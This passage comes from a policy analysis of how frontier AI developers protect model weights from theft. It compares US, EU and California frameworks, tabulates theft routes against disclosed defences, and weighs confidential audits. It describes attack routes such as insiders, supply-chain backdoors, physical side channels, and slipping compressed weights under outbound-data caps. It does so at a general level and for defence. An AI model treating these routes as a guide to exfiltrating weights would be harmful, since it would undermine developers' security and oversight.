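| White House accord | No, the companies joined voluntarily | Depends on standards still to come |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | No, but it may enter federal contracts | Insiders, other customers in the same data centre, supply-chain attackers and AI-assisted attackers, with no set level |
| RAND's SL3 standard | No | By RAND's definition of SL3, crime syndicates and insiders |
| CAISI's framework | No | Not public in the workshop programme |
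| EU code of practice | No, but signing it helps a company show that it obeys a binding law | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | "Internal or external parties", with no set level |

The newest defence is the accord, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. If the standards are set at something like SL3, the audits could confirm that the companies can keep out criminals, but would provide little evidence about whether they can keep out states.

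NIST's draft covers the computing environment inside a data centre. It recommends confidential computing, strict limits on each user's access, and human approval before a company deploys a model. It also warns that training across several sites exposes the connections between them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the draft leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. A developer could therefore follow every recommendation and still have no defence against a bribed technician. NIST accepted comments until September 25. Wiley Rein expects the final version to matter more than its voluntary status suggests, because earlier NIST publications have become conditions of federal contracts.

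NIST's July workshop included two other proposals, a standard for SL3 from RAND and a framework for a data centre security standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI developers. The programme gives only the titles of these talks. With an SL3 standard, auditors would at least know what to look for at a level that leading developers are reportedly close to.

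The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. A company can show compliance by following the code of practice, which calls for naming the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. It is unclear how this fits with Anthropic's exclusion of staff who can reach the weights. Anthropic (2026) says it deals with such legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so the exclusion may not apply there.

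California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights, but each developer chooses how strong that security should be. The law mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a law of this kind may lead cautious lawyers to advise companies to promise less.

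The law also leaves a gap in reporting, because it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. If a state stole a model and used it quietly for research, the company would not have to report the theft. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. Under that definition, the absence of known thefts would be somewhat better evidence that none had happened, although companies still could not report thefts they had not noticed.

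### Route by route

The table covers what developers have said publicly. "Not public" means the information is missing from the documents discussed here, but the defence may still exist.

| Route | Main defence | Has a developer said it is in use? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws and stolen logins | Little software near the weights, fast repairs, hardware keys | Yes. Anthropic reports keys, hourly logins and tighter isolation. How much software runs beside its weights is not public | Zero-days, and tokens that programs use to log in to each other |
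| Suppliers | Fixed package versions, waiting periods, signed software, vetted vendors | Yes, for software, by Anthropic and OpenAI. Checks on accelerators are not public | Patient backdoors and chips altered at the factory |
| Insiders | Two-person approval and restricted software | Yes, by Anthropic. The number of people who can reach the weights is not public | Careless approvers, administrators, and staff under threat from a state |
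| Servers that run the model | Confidential computing | Not public. Anthropic helped write a design guide, but this is not among its ten listed controls | Flaws in approved programs, and physical attacks on the chip |
| Physical access and side channels | Guarded rooms, searches, shielding | Partly. Anthropic describes office security and has set a goal for data centres. Shielding is not public | Bribed technicians, devices on memory connections, and leaked keys |
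| Network exit | A cap on outgoing data | Yes, by Anthropic. The size of the cap, and whether hardware enforces it, are not public | Compressed weights, small secrets, and drives that somebody carries out |
| Public interface | Hidden reasoning, and bans on accounts that distil | Yes, by Anthropic and OpenAI | Training on ordinary answers, through accounts that look honest |

There is least evidence about defences for running servers and defences against physical attacks. These are also the areas where developers depend most on chipmakers and data centre owners. A developer that rents its machines may not know every defence that is in place.

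Even a plain "yes" in the table can cover defences of very different strength. A cap on outgoing data might allow a terabyte a day or a gigabyte a day, and a thief who could compress the weights would need hours under the first cap and months under the second. Two-person approval might cover every copy of the weights or only those on the main servers. Without such details, an outsider can tell that a company has thought about a route of theft but not how long its defence would delay a thief.

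### Secrecy and confidential audits

Keeping some of this secret frustrates readers, but developers have good reasons to do it, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers more than anyone else. A thief who knew the exact cap could send data just below it, and one who knew which clusters lacked monitoring would start there. In its August report, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten controls and did not identify the six, according to rud.is.

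Outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a defence secret or doesn't have it. A company with weak security has even more reason to stay quiet than one with strong security, and it can give the same explanation for its silence.

A confidential audit could solve much of this problem. The auditor would see the full list of controls, try to get past them and give the company a complete report. The public would get a short statement giving the date of the test, the systems it covered, the level of attacker the auditor imitated, and whether the company had fixed the serious faults. Thieves couldn't learn from this statement how to get in. They might learn from a poor result which company to try first, but they can already learn something similar from the press reports, and an intelligence agency probably has its own ways of finding out.

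Companies already share sensitive information in private. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's six members have agreed to exchange details of vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic's scaling policy also contains most of the rules that a confidential audit would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must also say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the hidden material affects any of their disagreements with the company. Anthropic could apply the same procedure to its weight security now, without waiting for a model that automates research.

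Audits would also bring risks. An auditor who kept detailed reports on six frontier developers would be a very attractive target, as the theft from Mercor suggests. The auditor could reduce this risk by working only on the developer's premises and leaving the full report there. A developer that pays its auditor can also choose a lenient one, unless someone else selects the auditor or sets the test.

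An audit also describes only the period it covers. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for a week, and the intruder attacked during that week. To catch such lapses, auditors would need to return without warning or have continuous access to records that show when a company makes an exception to its rules. Anthropic says it is working to reduce the exceptions to its own controls, and it would be useful for an auditor to publish how many there are.

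The lack of an agreed standard is a more immediate obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation says developers currently have to treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for checking them. It suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI clusters need different ones. Auditors could start using these before the accord's standards are ready.

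A private auditor could test most SL3 measures in this way, because criminals and insiders use methods that security firms know well. Testing a defence against a state is harder, since the auditor would have fewer zero-days than the attacker and could not legally threaten an employee's family or intercept a shipment of chips. Under Nevo's plan, US government agencies would do this testing, because they have many of the same tools as the foreign agencies a developer would have to stop.
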